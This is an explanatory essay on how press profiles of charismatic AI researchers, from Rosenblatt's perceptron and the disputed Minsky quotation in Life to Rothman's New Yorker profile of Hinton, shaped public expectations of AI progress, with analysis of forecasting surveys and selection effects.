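# How journalistic profiles of charismatic researchers have shaped beliefs about AI progress

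## What is a profile, and how could one change what people expect of AI?

A profile is a long article about one person's character, history and vision. Since 1958 newspapers and magazines have often explained artificial intelligence (AI) to the public through profiles and through shorter stories centred on a confident researcher. Frank Rosenblatt, the psychologist who built an early learning machine called the perceptron, was one of the first subjects. Later ones include Marvin Minsky, who helped found AI research at MIT, Henry Markram, a neuroscientist who promised a computer simulation of the human brain, and Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's systems. Journalists now write about the heads of the companies that build those systems in the same way.

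These profiles report on both a person and a technology, and most readers can judge the person far better than the technology. Some of the predictions in them came true and others failed, and some sceptics were wrong too. Their effect on anyone's beliefs is harder to establish than their contents.

### Profiles, news reports, interviews and opinion

IPTC, a body that sets technical standards for news, defines a profile as an account of what someone in the news has done or how they have lived, and says the subject is usually still alive. It has separate labels for current-events reports, which cover what is happening at the time; interviews, which report a dialogue and give the source a significant voice; opinion pieces, which reflect the author's views; and forecasts, which give opinions about the outcome of a future event. A profile of an AI researcher may contain many forecasts without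 carrying the forecast label.

Opinion pieces, interviews and profiles differ in who is responsible for a claim. In an opinion piece, it is the author. In a question-and-answer interview, it is the speaker, and the reader can see the questions. A profile writer mixes narration with the subject's beliefs, sometimes within one sentence, so the reader has to work out whether the writer or the subject is vouching for each claim.

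Several of the best-known cases are news reports or features rather than profiles in the strict sense. The journalist Robert Wright (2026) recalls coming across one such news report, a New York Times story centred on Hinton whose headline began "The Godfather of A.I. Leaves Google". The features present claims about the technology through a portrait of a researcher, so it makes sense to count them as profiles in a wider sense. A short news story has less room to describe character, but it can also base a claim about AI on one researcher's reputation.

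### How Joshua Rothman wrote about Geoffrey Hinton

Joshua Rothman's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2023) is a New Yorker profile of Hinton, about 10,000 words long. Rothman later gave an unusually full account of his method, discussing the profile passage by passage with the writing coach Chip Scanlan for Nieman Storyboard, a website about narrative journalism.

The magazine was planning an issue on AI, and Hinton had recently begun to warn publicly about it. Rothman prepared by reading histories of the field and a deep learning textbook, and by taking an online course in linear algebra. After one short video call, he spent four nights at Hinton's cottage on a private island in Ontario. He spoke to no one else about Hinton beforehand because he wanted to "encounter him fresh". He told Scanlan that he talked to maybe a dozen people on background afterwards, and quoted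 only a few to keep the story focused on one person.

Much of the work went into scenes. Rothman recorded the conversations, took photographs, and wrote up each day from memory and notes. When Hinton brought out a dead dragonfly and compared its metamorphosis to the way an AI system emerges from its training data, Rothman knew almost at once that the first section would end there. His editor, Henry Finder, replaced a longer description of Hinton's life with "grief-shadowed." The magazine's fact-checkers spoke to Hinton's sister, but they had to rely on Hinton's recollection for a remark his father made about Soviet tanks in Prague in 1968. Fact-checkers can also confirm that Hinton believes a language model understands what it reads, but they can't determine whether he is right.

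The profile was careful journalism, but it offered little technical evidence. Rothman spends several paragraphs on Hinton felling a cedar with a chainsaw, and one sentence on AlexNet, the image-recognition network that marked the breakthrough of 2012. That sentence credits AlexNet with eventually reaching human-level accuracy but gives no error rate. The main evidence for ChatGPT's understanding is its explanation of a pun by Hinton, who had written that Fox News was an "oxy moron", with a space. The explanation included the allusion to the drug OxyContin. Hinton was astonished, and Rothman adds that this level of understanding seemed to open a new era. That may be true, but a reader cannot tell from one success, chosen by the man it impressed, how often the system failed at similar tasks.

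A profile's style can also affect what readers expect of AI. "Learning, not knowledge, was the engine of intelligence" reads like a statement of fact, though researchers fought over that position for decades. Rothman explained to Scanlan that he had written the line himself in free indirect style, in which the narration unfolds from inside a character's head. Quoting Hinton would have interrupted that effect. The sceptics who think people overrate AI appear as an unnamed group. The two other AI scientists whom Rothman quotes, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, shared the Turing Award with Hinton, although LeCun openly disagrees with him about the danger.

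Hinton was reluctant to explain the Boltzmann machine, one of his early neural networks, because he feared that a simplified account would mislead Rothman, who would then mislead others. Rothman dealt with this problem by using good metaphors. He compares backpropagation, the procedure by which a network traces its errors back through its layers and adjusts its connections, to a court in which jurors pass the blame to whoever misinformed them. The comparison gives a reader a rough idea of how the method works, but not of how well it works.

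Hinton's conviction comes across strongly. "It wasn't really faith—it was just completely obvious to me," he said of his decades with an unfashionable idea. He was right, but a scientist whose idea later collapsed could have said the same thing just as firmly, and a good writer who spent four days on an island with that scientist would have made it just as moving.

### Claims about now and claims about later

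A capability claim is about what a system can do now, while a dated prediction is about what will be possible, or will happen, by a given time. LeCun, who then ran AI at Meta, gave Rothman an example of each. He said that any cat can jump across several pieces of furniture to the top of a shelf, and that no AI system came anywhere close to doing that "today". Someone with access to the robots of 2023 could have tested this claim. He also predicted that solving such problems of physical intuition would be the big challenge of the next decade. This prediction has a loose date and no resolution criterion (an observation, fixed in advance, that decides whether it came true), so people will be able to argue either way in 2033.

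Claims about what AI can do now need different evidence from forecasts of what it will do. Savannah Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, defines AI hype as performance claims, capability narratives or system descriptions that lack empirical or rigorous theoretical support. For empirical support, she asks for reproducible research whose results hold outside the original experiment. This is a sensible, if strict, test for a capability claim. A forecast cannot pass it in the same way, because the predicted event has not happened yet. At best, forecasters can state their confidence, give their reasons and provide a record of earlier forecasts. That record may also show that a forecaster was too cautious. Hinton, for example, once thought his work might come to fruition a century later, after his death.

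### Why people believe a particular person

In everyday speech, "charisma" means charm. The German sociologist Max Weber gave the word a more exact meaning in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922). He distinguished three grounds on which people accept authority as legitimate: belief in legal rules, belief in long-standing tradition, and devotion to an exceptional individual. Charisma is the quality for which followers treat such an individual as having exceptional powers. Weber's definition depends on the followers' recognition, whether or not the powers are real. He put heroes and prophets on the same level as shamans, and included Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, while allowing that Smith might have been a swindler.

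*Charisma disenchanted* (2013), a study of Weber and his critics, argues that charismatic authority comes more from followers' recognition than from a leader's magnetism. If that is correct, publishing a profile of a charismatic scientist is itself an act of recognition, and it invites others to recognize the scientist too.

Weber's idea of charismatic authority applies only loosely to magazine readers. By authority he meant that people obey commands, and he expressly excluded mere influence, such as the kind that comes from skill in discussion. A doctoral student who spends years on a supervisor's unpopular idea is fairly close to Weber's disciple, but for magazine readers charisma can only mean something weaker, a readiness to accept a claim because of who makes it.

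Weber's remarks on proof apply better here. He wrote that followers look for a sign, originally a miracle, and that a leader who goes too long without success is likely to lose authority. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, a radio broadcast that drew on the same island visit, the New Yorker's editor, David Remnick, asked why Hinton was so important. Rothman replied that Hinton had believed in the technology when nobody thought it would work, and had "ultimately been proven right". That is a good reason to respect Hinton's judgement of neural networks, but a weaker reason to accept his view of what they will do to society, which has yet to be proven. Anyone who makes a prediction about events decades away also delays the test, and can keep their authority in the meantime.

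### What a promise does before it comes true

Weber helps to explain why people trust a speaker. The sociology of expectations studies how promises about a technology then attract money, people and rules, and so change its course. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, proposed that scholars stop trying to predict the future and instead study how people use ideas about it in the present to "marshal resources, coordinate activities and manage uncertainty".

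Nik Brown and Mike Michael studied xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs and tissues into people. In the early 1990s, a leading British company in the field predicted clinical trials in 1996. Brown and Michael later interviewed researchers, surgeons, regulators and patients' representatives, who looked back on those hopes as rather naïve. One regulator recalled that the regulatory committee had a transplant surgeon and no neurologists because whole-organ transplants, which did not yet work, had seemed close.

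The general strength of such effects is debatable. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars formed in 2002, treats expectations as "fundamentally decisive" for the fortunes of technologies. Brown and Michael are more careful, insisting on separating representations of the future from actual effects and noting that many expected futures never arrived. The committee's membership is evidence of an effect, while a stirring article on pig hearts would, on its own, only be evidence of a representation.

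They also borrow the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's idea of the "certainty trough". People who use scientific knowledge at one remove feel surer of it than the people who produce it in the laboratory, who know how fragile it is. Scientists move between these positions. When they raise money, they act as users of their own research and make stronger claims. The interview sample was small and came from medicine, so the pattern is a hypothesis when applied to AI. If it holds, it matters which role a researcher was playing when a reporter arrived. It also suggests that reporters, who hear the promise but don't experience the daily failures, are in the position where it is easiest to feel certain.

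### From a remark to a decision

Thais describes a cycle in which technical development, media coverage, public perception and regulation keep influencing one another. A single article's influence is easier to examine as a chain of steps, each of which needs its own evidence: a researcher speaks, a writer selects what to include, an editor sharpens it, others repeat it, and a reader, funder or official acts on it.

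The best evidence of a remark is a recording or a paper from the time. Hinton's conversation with Rothman about whether people could simply unplug AI was recorded. In the WNYC Studios transcript, Hinton says that "if the UN really worked", something like it could possibly stop the development, but that even then AI is so useful that it would go ahead. Moments later he says that stopping might be sensible, "but it's far too late". In the magazine, Rothman printed the condition about the UN and left out "far too late". In the broadcast's title, Hinton declares it "far too late" to stop artificial intelligence, with no condition. Both versions are based on things he said, but a person who saw only the title would come away with a less qualified verdict than a reader of the magazine.

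If no drafts survive, readers can also use this comparison of headline and text to detect where an editor sharpened a claim. It is harder to trace how a writer chose what to include, because that requires notes, lists of interviewees and unused quotations. Even Rothman's generous account does not include what he heard from the people he left out.

Coverage of Hinton repeats the same details and wording. Rothman told Scanlan that almost everyone who writes about Hinton runs through his family tree. The "godfather" label appears in the Times headline, the New Yorker title and the broadcast. Profiles can also lead to books and broadcasts. Stephen Witt's New Yorker profile of Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang led to a book, and WNYC Studios' *Why the Tech Giant Nvidia May Own the Future* later featured Witt. These examples show how profiles spread, but they don't show that anyone believed the claims.

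One way to find out whether a profile changed what people believe is to ask its readers. Wright interviewed Hinton for an article in 1984, then lost track of him for long stretches. He gathered from the Times story that Hinton's approach "had worked", so powerfully that Hinton was now worried. This is direct testimony, but from an unusually well-prepared reader writing three years later. Experiments can test readers' beliefs more systematically.

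Showing that a profile changed what someone did requires the most evidence. Useful evidence would be meeting minutes, a letter or a grant application that cites the profile, or a statement from the person who made the decision. Early statements are more reliable than late ones because, as Brown and Michael point out, people tend to revise their memory of what they expected to fit what happened.

A decision that follows an article is weak evidence that the article caused it. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 drew public attention to AI and could have prompted an editor and a minister to act independently. The official may also have heard the researcher in person. Before the profile appeared, Hinton had been talking to a very senior official in the European Commission, as he mentions on the WNYC Studios recording. Magazines pick subjects who already have money and standing, so a researcher's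 existing influence may be the reason for the profile. Google had bought Hinton's three-person company for $44 million a decade before Rothman visited. An official may also cite a well-known article to defend a choice already made. Showing that the article influenced the decision requires a document or witness connecting the two, and some reason to think the decision would otherwise have been different.

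## What did the press say about the perceptron and Shakey, and did the researchers say it?

In July 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a new kind of computer, to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Twelve years later Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Both statements became standard examples of AI hype. Rosenblatt and Minsky also published their own work in those years, so we can compare their writing with the press reports.

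### What the perceptron did

The Office of Naval Research began supporting the perceptron project in July 1957, when Rosenblatt was a research psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo. A year later the Navy presented the project to reporters at the US Weather Bureau in Suitland, Maryland. *perceptron* (Dobson and Mosteirin, 2025), a book about Rosenblatt and his invention, describes the demonstration. Nobody had yet built a perceptron, so a program on the bureau's IBM 704 simulated one. The program read punched cards, each with a square on the left or the right. After 30 or 40 examples it had learned to tell the two kinds apart, and in 100 trials it gave the right answer 97 times.

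Rosenblatt (1958) explained the mechanism that summer in *Research Trends*, his laboratory's own magazine. A perceptron has a grid of sensors randomly connected to a layer of "association units". One group of units pushes towards one answer and another group towards the other, and the machine gives the answer with the stronger total. During training, the experimenter forces the correct answer, and the active units behind it gain strength. A new pattern that excites many of the same units then tends to get the same answer.

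This was real learning, and the computer scientist Kilian Weinberger told Smithsonian Magazine that it was very impressive for the hardware of the time. But the machine compared patterns by how much they overlapped on its sensors, not by shape. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with many of the people involved, explains that the perceptron could not have told squares from triangles if the cards in the demonstration had shown them at about the same size, placed at random on either side. Rosenblatt conceded in 1962 that his simplest perceptrons could not transfer what they had learned about a square on the left to a square on the right that touched none of the same sensors.

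### Who expected it to be conscious?

The Times attributed its famous list of the perceptron's abilities to the Navy, not to Rosenblatt. The story also said that later perceptrons would recognize people, call out their names and instantly translate speech from one language into another. It introduced these claims with "it was predicted" and did not say who made the prediction.

In a passage of the same story that Dobson and Mosteirin quote, Rosenblatt said it would be possible in principle to build brains that could reproduce themselves on an assembly line and would be conscious of their existence. The story's opening sentence looks like a stronger version of this remark. Rosenblatt was talking about what someone might build one day, and he gave no date, but the opening said the Navy expected it of the computer it had just unveiled. Either an official or a reporter could have dropped the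 words "in principle". The omission matters because a person can believe that conscious machines are possible in principle without believing that anyone is close to making one.

A second Times article that month quoted Rosenblatt more directly. It reported that the perceptron would be able to read print and handwriting and understand spoken commands, and that translating speech would take only one more step, though he called that step difficult. Other papers were less restrained. The Daily Boston Globe said the Navy was well on the way to a robot that could think, and one newspaper used the headline "Shades of Frankenstein!"

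### What Rosenblatt wrote himself

Rosenblatt himself made bold claims in his *Research Trends* article. He opens by recalling the thinking machines of science fiction, then announces that "we are now about to witness the birth of such a machine". It would perceive, recognize and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control".

Herbert Nichols of the Christian Science Monitor used almost exactly those words in his report on the demonstration. The phrase matches Rosenblatt's article so closely that Nichols must have taken it from him or from the project's publicity, though Dobson and Mosteirin treat it as a reporter's mistake, since the perceptron did need training.

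Rosenblatt had only weak support for this claim, the most striking in the article, because it rested on a theorem about a machine that did not exist. He admitted in the article that his first design, left to itself, ended up giving the same answer to everything. According to the theorem, which he found later, a modified perceptron whose units lose strength over time would sort any environment into meaningful classes without a trainer. Simulations of this design were still under way, and he hoped to have a working model within a year.

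Elsewhere he was much more exact. He predicted that a perceptron with 100 association units in each group, after seeing 100 squares and 100 circles, would correctly identify 92% of the shapes it had seen before and 85% of new ones. With unlimited training, both rates would settle at about 89%. These were modest predictions that anyone who built the machine could check.

Rosenblatt also made the predictions about language. He wrote that the perceptron could, in principle, read print and handwriting and respond to spoken commands, and that an automatic translator would be one stage beyond that. The Times reported much the same thing. He also imagined perceptrons writing abstracts for researchers, landing aircraft, and traveling on spacecraft as robot passengers to describe other planets. But he cautioned that nobody could yet evaluate such speculation, that the basic theory was in its infancy,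 and that "we cannot expect practical applications in the immediate future". He thought the next stage might take from two to ten years. The passages that historians quote from the Times contain the predictions and one word of caution, "difficult", but not this general warning.

The article does not mention consciousness or self-reproduction. When the New Yorker interviewed Rosenblatt that December, its writers asked what the perceptron could not do. He threw up his hands and answered, "Love. Hope. Despair. Human nature, in short." When they asked about the perceptron's practical use, he replied that in such matters use follows invention. He also said that Marshall Yovits, who oversaw the project for the Navy, disapproved of loose talk about mechanical brains and preferred the term "self-organizing system", and added that any brain is precisely that.

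The New Yorker called the perceptron the first serious rival to the human brain and credited it with "what amounts to original thought". Olazaran found that Rosenblatt made a similar claim in a 1959 paper, which describes the perceptron as the first machine "capable of having original ideas".

Rosenblatt's tone depended on his audience. In *The Perceptron* (1958), written for a psychology journal, he began with three questions about how a biological system senses information, stores it and uses it to recognize things. He said researchers had made appreciable progress on only the first. This fits the pattern Brown and Michael found among scientists raising money.

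### Rosenblatt's complaint about the press

In the preface to his 1962 book *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt listed the popular press's handling of the first announcement among the reasons for the hostile reaction to his research. He wrote that reporters had shown the discretion of "a pack of happy bloodhounds". He cited a headline from Tulsa, Oklahoma, about a Frankenstein monster and a Navy robot that thinks, and remarked that such headlines were hardly designed to inspire scientific confidence.

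He was right about Tulsa, but his complaint is much less fair to the Times, whose claims about reading, speech and translation closely follow his own article. He also leaves out his part in arranging the publicity. He had come to Maryland to show the program to the national press.

The Navy wanted the coverage too. A good story benefited the funder, the laboratory, Rosenblatt and the newspapers. Yovits told Olazaran that Rosenblatt got a lot of publicity and that "we welcomed it for many reasons". He explained that a government office had to issue press releases so that people knew what it was doing and would keep supporting it. In his preface, Rosenblatt (1962) credits Yovits's office with backing both his research programmes, at Buffalo and at Cornell's main campus in Ithaca.

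Dobson and Mosteirin conclude that it is "not exactly clear" who oversold the perceptron. Their publisher, punctum books, blames the financial supporters, the press and the inventor, Rosenblatt, together in its summary of their book, *Perceptron*. The evidence from 1958 better supports the publisher's summary, although each party's share of the blame differs from claim to claim. Rosenblatt made the predictions about translation and original ideas. The claim about consciousness began as a remark of his that somebody else strengthened, and the newspapers came up with the Frankenstein headlines themselves.

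### What publicity did to the dispute and to the money

Rosenblatt's main rivals worked on symbolic AI, which gives a machine explicit rules for manipulating symbols instead of training a network. Minsky, who had attended the same high school as Rosenblatt, became their best-known spokesman. The two argued so fiercely at conferences around 1960 that colleagues remembered it as a spectator sport.

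Olazaran calls Rosenblatt's claims, made both inside and outside the research community, the catalyst of the controversy. The people he interviewed linked some of the ill feeling to the press coverage. Yovits said that many researchers at MIT thought Rosenblatt mainly wanted publicity, so they disparaged everything he did. Charles Rosen, who led work on neural networks at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), thought Minsky was upset to see an "upstart" win fame and press attention in a field that Minsky had tried and abandoned. Both witnesses were on Rosenblatt's side, and Rosen was guessing at Minsky's motives. But the rivals' own language supports their accounts. The historian Pamela McCorduck quoted an unnamed scientist who called Rosenblatt "a press agent's dream".

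Rosenblatt had a strong personal effect on other researchers. W. W. Bledsoe, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, recalled that Rosenblatt irritated many people, charmed at least as many, and could be so convincing that "he just had to be right". This is close to Weber's idea of charisma, though the people who felt it were trained scientists rather than magazine readers.

Disagreement over funding intensified the dispute. In about 1963 Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert began a study of what perceptrons could not do, which they published as *Perceptrons* in 1969. Minsky told Olazaran that by 1965 the neural network groups "were trying to get money to build bigger machines" although their results were poor. Papert later wrote that the book was motivated partly by seeing funds and effort wasted on misleading attempts to put such networks to practical use.

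Olazaran thinks important points are missing from the popular history in which Rosenblatt oversold the perceptron, his rivals exposed him, and funding for neural networks collapsed as a punishment. Rosenblatt published long lists of his machines' limitations. The leading groups were in technical trouble by the mid-1960s, well before *Perceptrons* came out, because they could not find a good way to train networks with several layers. In a later article, Olazaran argued that the official story, in which the field had to abandon neural networks, took hold because symbolic AI had become the established approach, with its own funding and authority.

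Rosenblatt's contract at Cornell with the Navy, his main sponsor, ran until 1971, the year he died in a boating accident at 43. There is fairly good evidence that publicity made him enemies, but much less evidence that it gained or lost him money. Yovits's remark explains why the Navy sought attention, but it isn't evidence of what the publicity achieved.

### Life magazine visits Shakey

Rosen's group at SRI gave up neural networks during the 1960s and moved to robotics, using the symbolic approach. Its robot, which the researchers called Shakey, was a wheeled box with a camera and a range finder on top. A computer in another room controlled it.

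In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a 1970 article for Life, the journalist Brad Darrach tells the story of Shakey as an eyewitness. In his account, a scientist types an instruction to push a block off a platform. The robot rolls down a corridor at about four miles an hour, guiding itself by the baseboards, and looks in at each open door until it finds the right room. The platform is a foot high, too high for the robot's wheels. Darrach gets gooseflesh as he realizes that the robot is "thinking the same thing I am thinking". It spots a ramp across the room and pushes it up to the platform. Only one corner touches, so the robot nudges the ramp straight, then drives up and pushes the block off.

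Darrach soon moves from this scene to much larger claims. He writes that, with the right devices and some basic instructions, the robot could travel about the moon for months without a signal from earth, collecting rocks and laying planks across crevices. He says its computer "demonstrates that machines can think". He then introduces Minsky as a polymath who told him "with quiet certitude" that "in from three to eight years" there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months later.

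This prediction is unusually clear because it has a deadline, 1978 at the latest, and a list of tasks to check. Darrach writes that he smiled at his own "instant credulity" and asked other AI researchers about the timetable. He reports that many thought it somewhat wishful, and "give us 15 years" was a common remark, but all agreed that such a machine would come and could wipe out war and poverty.

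That check makes the article more persuasive than a bare quotation would. It leaves readers thinking that the experts disagreed only about whether to expect the machine in eight years or fifteen. Darrach names none of those who said fifteen, and a survey two years later found researchers much more divided. He does report that many computer scientists dismissed talk of independent machines as "cybernetic hoopla", but he describes most of them as engineers preoccupied with hardware. He calls Minsky and those like him "admirable, even heroic", and portrays them as embarked on a Promethean adventure and haunted by what they have done. The portrait encourages readers to trust the visionaries over the sceptics but offers no technical argument for doing so.

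The article also contains sober passages that later writers haven't quoted. It says that the robot understood about 100 words of written English, that no program could cope with a large vocabulary, and that computers had trouble telling spoken words from noise. Papert told Darrach that it took a page of instructions to make a machine understand that when Mary had a little lamb, she did not have it for lunch. A careful reader could have doubted from these passages that a machine would be able to read Shakespeare by 1978.

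### The case against the article

Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, collected reasons to distrust Darrach's reporting. The most damaging comes from Bert Raphael, one of the leaders of the Shakey project, who spent a lot of time with Darrach. Raphael told McCorduck that the group was switching from one computer to another throughout the visit and "never demonstrated anything for him". If so, Darrach invented his opening scene. Raphael also said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

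Some of Darrach's errors can be confirmed without testimony. He spells the robot's name "Shaky" throughout and calls Alan Turing "Ronald Turing". The passage about the moon is absurd. Daniel Crevier, another historian of AI, wrote that the real robot could barely negotiate straight corridors.

Rosen remembered the article more kindly, telling Olazaran that it contained "a lot of rubbish" but described Shakey "pretty well". He and Raphael could both be right. Darrach may have learned from conversation, papers or film what the robot was supposed to do, and then described it roughly correctly while falsely presenting it as something he had watched.

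Rosen also said that the group "got a lot of notoriety" from the article. Olazaran suspects that this helped SRI win funding. It may have, but this is only his impression. He also notes that, as in Rosenblatt's case, the researchers gave the press access and then objected to the coverage.

According to McCorduck, Minsky wrote a long rebuttal denying the quotations attributed to him. Crevier reports that he issued a letter denouncing the article after seeing his statement in print. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said that Darrach had made the quotation up. He said that at the time he had shared the "realism" of his colleague John McCarthy, who used to say that hard work would produce an intelligent system in four to four hundred years.

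### How far to believe Minsky's denial

Minsky's own publications are useful evidence because he wrote them before he had anything to deny. In 1961 he said he was very optimistic about the eventual outcome of the work and that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He was 33, so his prediction allowed about half a century, and he hedged it with "may". In 1967 he made a stronger prediction. He was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved.

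In 1967 Minsky was convinced that success would come within a generation, which counts against his later claim to have thought it might take four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing McCarthy's joke before 1981, when the optimism of the 1960s had already become an embarrassment to the field. The earliest similar remark Muehlhauser found from McCarthy himself dates from 1977. Minsky may have revised his memory to fit what happened, without intending to deceive.

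The same statement also counts against Darrach's version. A generation is perhaps 25 or 30 years, which would put success in the 1990s. Minsky would have had to cut his estimate by well over half in three years to say three to eight years in 1970, although the machines of the day could barely handle a nursery rhyme. He might have spoken more loosely to a reporter than he wrote for publication, as Rosenblatt seems to have done. A date that early was also conceivable at the time. The mathematician I. J. Good had guessed in 1962 that machines would begin an explosive development of science in 1978, the last year of the range attributed to Minsky, though by 1970 Good had moved his date for a machine far cleverer than any human to about 1994.

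Minsky's early denial deserves more weight than the 1997 interview because he made it in response to the article itself. It also fits what Raphael said about the other quotations. The only evidence against it is the word of a reporter who got Turing's name wrong and, if Raphael was right, described a demonstration that never happened. All this suggests that Minsky was a serious optimist about AI in 1970, but that the phrase "from three to eight years" is probably not a reliable record of what he said, though he may have said something like it.

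### How the quotation is used now

Writers still repeat the quotation attributed to Minsky, often without his denial. When Olazaran reprinted it in 1991, he noted on the same page that Minsky had disowned it. In 2016 Muehlhauser described the Life article as a commonly cited source of early AI hype, and in 2025 and 2026 lists of failed predictions still included the quotation without the denial.

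Compilers like them because the speaker was a founder of the field, the deadline was short, and the prediction failed completely. The 1967 sentence is less convenient because a compiler who used it would have to explain how long a generation lasts and what "substantially solved" means.

In 1970 the disputed quotation made human-level AI, meaning AI that can do about everything an adult human mind can, seem close. Today the people who cite it mostly want to discount forecasts of such AI. Before he began his study, Muehlhauser had already encountered their argument that the field has repeatedly promised too much, so today's projections are probably too optimistic as well. The quotation is the most vivid example for this argument because it suggests that leading experts once expected human-level AI within a few years and were wrong by decades, so confident experts today are no more reliable.

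The argument does not depend on Minsky's supposed words. Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and Good put his own dates in print. Muehlhauser agrees that hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but he also found that people commonly exaggerate it. His other example is Simon's 1960 statement that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Simon added that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with others face to face. This only partly defends him, because comparative advantage is about relative productivity, and he did say that machines would be technically capable of doing every job. Still, a reader who sees only the first half will picture a world without human workers, which he did not predict.

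Muehlhauser also found that after about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because earlier failures had made them cautious. This weakens the idea that AI researchers have always said it was close. The next wave of hype, in the early 1980s, was mainly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow commercial tasks.

Minsky's own writing shows that he was too optimistic. In 1967 he published a prediction that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. The problem was still unsolved when that generation ended in the 1990s.

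## Were the researchers in the headlines typical of their field?

In 1970, Life printed a prediction of human-level AI within eight years. Two years later, Donald Michie, who directed machine intelligence research at the University of Edinburgh, asked other computer scientists when they expected it. Most thought it was more than twenty years away, so the optimists who had made headlines were a minority, at least by then. In most studies that have counted whom reporters mention and quote in more recent coverage, a small group, much of it tied to AI companies, gets a large share of the attention.

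### What computer scientists expected in 1972

In the journal Nature, Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked on machine intelligence or close to it. They estimated how many years it would take to build a computing system with intelligence at an adult human level. Muehlhauser gives the results from a clearer table that other researchers published the same year: 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.)

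Michie wrote in the same article that complete working models of an intelligent system, "at the most primitive level", did not seem very far off. But he said there was no objective basis yet for forecasting the step from there to near-human performance. He also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would take over human affairs. About half of those who replied called it negligible and most of the rest called it substantial, a division that the Life article did not convey.

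In *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, the historian Rosamund Powell (2023) used archives to trace the survey's origin. Michie first used the questionnaire in June 1972 at a meeting of ten people at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como, about the social effects of their research. He gave them one copy for the first day and another for the last, with a scale from five to fifty years. He then sent the same survey to the 67. *Michie Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, had left open whether Michie ran the poll himself, and Powell's account answers that question.

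He published almost nothing about how he chose the 67 or how many people declined. Powell found that he had mostly invited friends and fellow insiders to the Serbelloni meeting, and the larger sample may have come from the same circles. People whose careers depended on machine intelligence would probably be more hopeful than average, so this bias would make the low share of optimists more striking.

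Katja Grace's *Michie and overoptimism* (2015) gives the median answer as fifty years, but that figure is imprecise. Respondents seem to have had only five answers to choose from, and Grace points out that people who would have said 35 years may have rounded up to fifty. If the middle group's real expectations were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median would be about 42. Muehlhauser adds that nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were, so someone who chose fifty years might still have seen a fair chance of success in ten.

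The published accounts also disagree on details. Grace counts 63 respondents, perhaps because four people skipped this question. AI Impacts reports that almost all participants expected human-level systems to take more than twenty years, which is hard to reconcile with the 27%. The two reports would be consistent if most of that 27% chose exactly twenty years, in which case hardly anyone gave a date as early as the one in Life.

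None of this supports the idea that the whole field expected human-level AI within a few years. The median was later than in almost every survey Grace could compare it with, most of which had medians of thirty to forty years. However, the survey can't show what the same people would have said in 1970, and some may have become more cautious by the time of the survey.

### How the boldest answer reaches print

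A selection effect is a distortion that arises because the people or statements that reach print are not a fair sample of the field. It can mislead readers even if every quotation is accurate.

Suppose that 27% of a field expects success within 20 years, as in Michie's survey. A writer interviews five researchers and prints only the boldest view, meaning the earliest date. Each interviewee has a 73% chance of not being one of the optimists, so the chance that none of the five is an optimist is 0.73 multiplied by itself five times, or about 21%. The chance that the printed view comes from an optimist is therefore

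1 − 0.73^5 ≈ 0.79

or about 79%. Nearly three-quarters of the field disagrees with that view, but it appears in almost four articles out of five.

More interviews make the problem worse if the writer still prints only the most optimistic answer. The chance of finding an optimist is 27% with one interview, 47% with two and 96% with ten. The same applies to pessimism. A writer who wanted the gloomiest of five answers would find someone who expected success to take more than fifty years about 93% of the time.

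The calculation assumes that the writer picks the five researchers independently and at random, that they give the same answers in an interview as they would on a questionnaire, and that the writer always chooses the earliest date. Five colleagues from one laboratory may share an opinion, in which case interviewing all of them adds little to interviewing one, and the chance falls back towards 27%. The chance rises above 79% if the reporter starts with people already known for bold predictions. Printing all five answers would remove most of the distortion, but a vague summary of what the other experts said might not. If a quarter of the people in the field were optimists, Darrach could easily have heard "give us 15 years" several times.

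### Who made the forecasts on record

The old AI predictions that survive are not a fair sample either. Muehlhauser sorted a much-used collection of 65 forecasts by individuals according to who had made them. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, and 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, many of whom were on the same mailing lists. Another 23 came from people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. These three groups supplied about 70% of the collection.

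The collection was compiled by contractors working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the futurists in the collection, had co-founded. MIRI had also created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. Muehlhauser suspects that people with different contacts, for example among machine learning researchers, might have found a fairly different set of forecasts. He therefore advises against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in the collection.

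The record of predictions is especially thin for the early decades. Apart from Michie's survey, Grace found only eleven predictions in it from before 1980. The survey covers several times as many people as those eleven predictions combined. Grace also says that public statements tend to be more optimistic than surveys, though her short article gives no figures for this. There is a plausible reason for the difference. Most early AI publications did not mention how soon human-level systems might arrive, and Muehlhauser suggests that researchers who doubted rapid progress had less motive to write about it than those who expected it.

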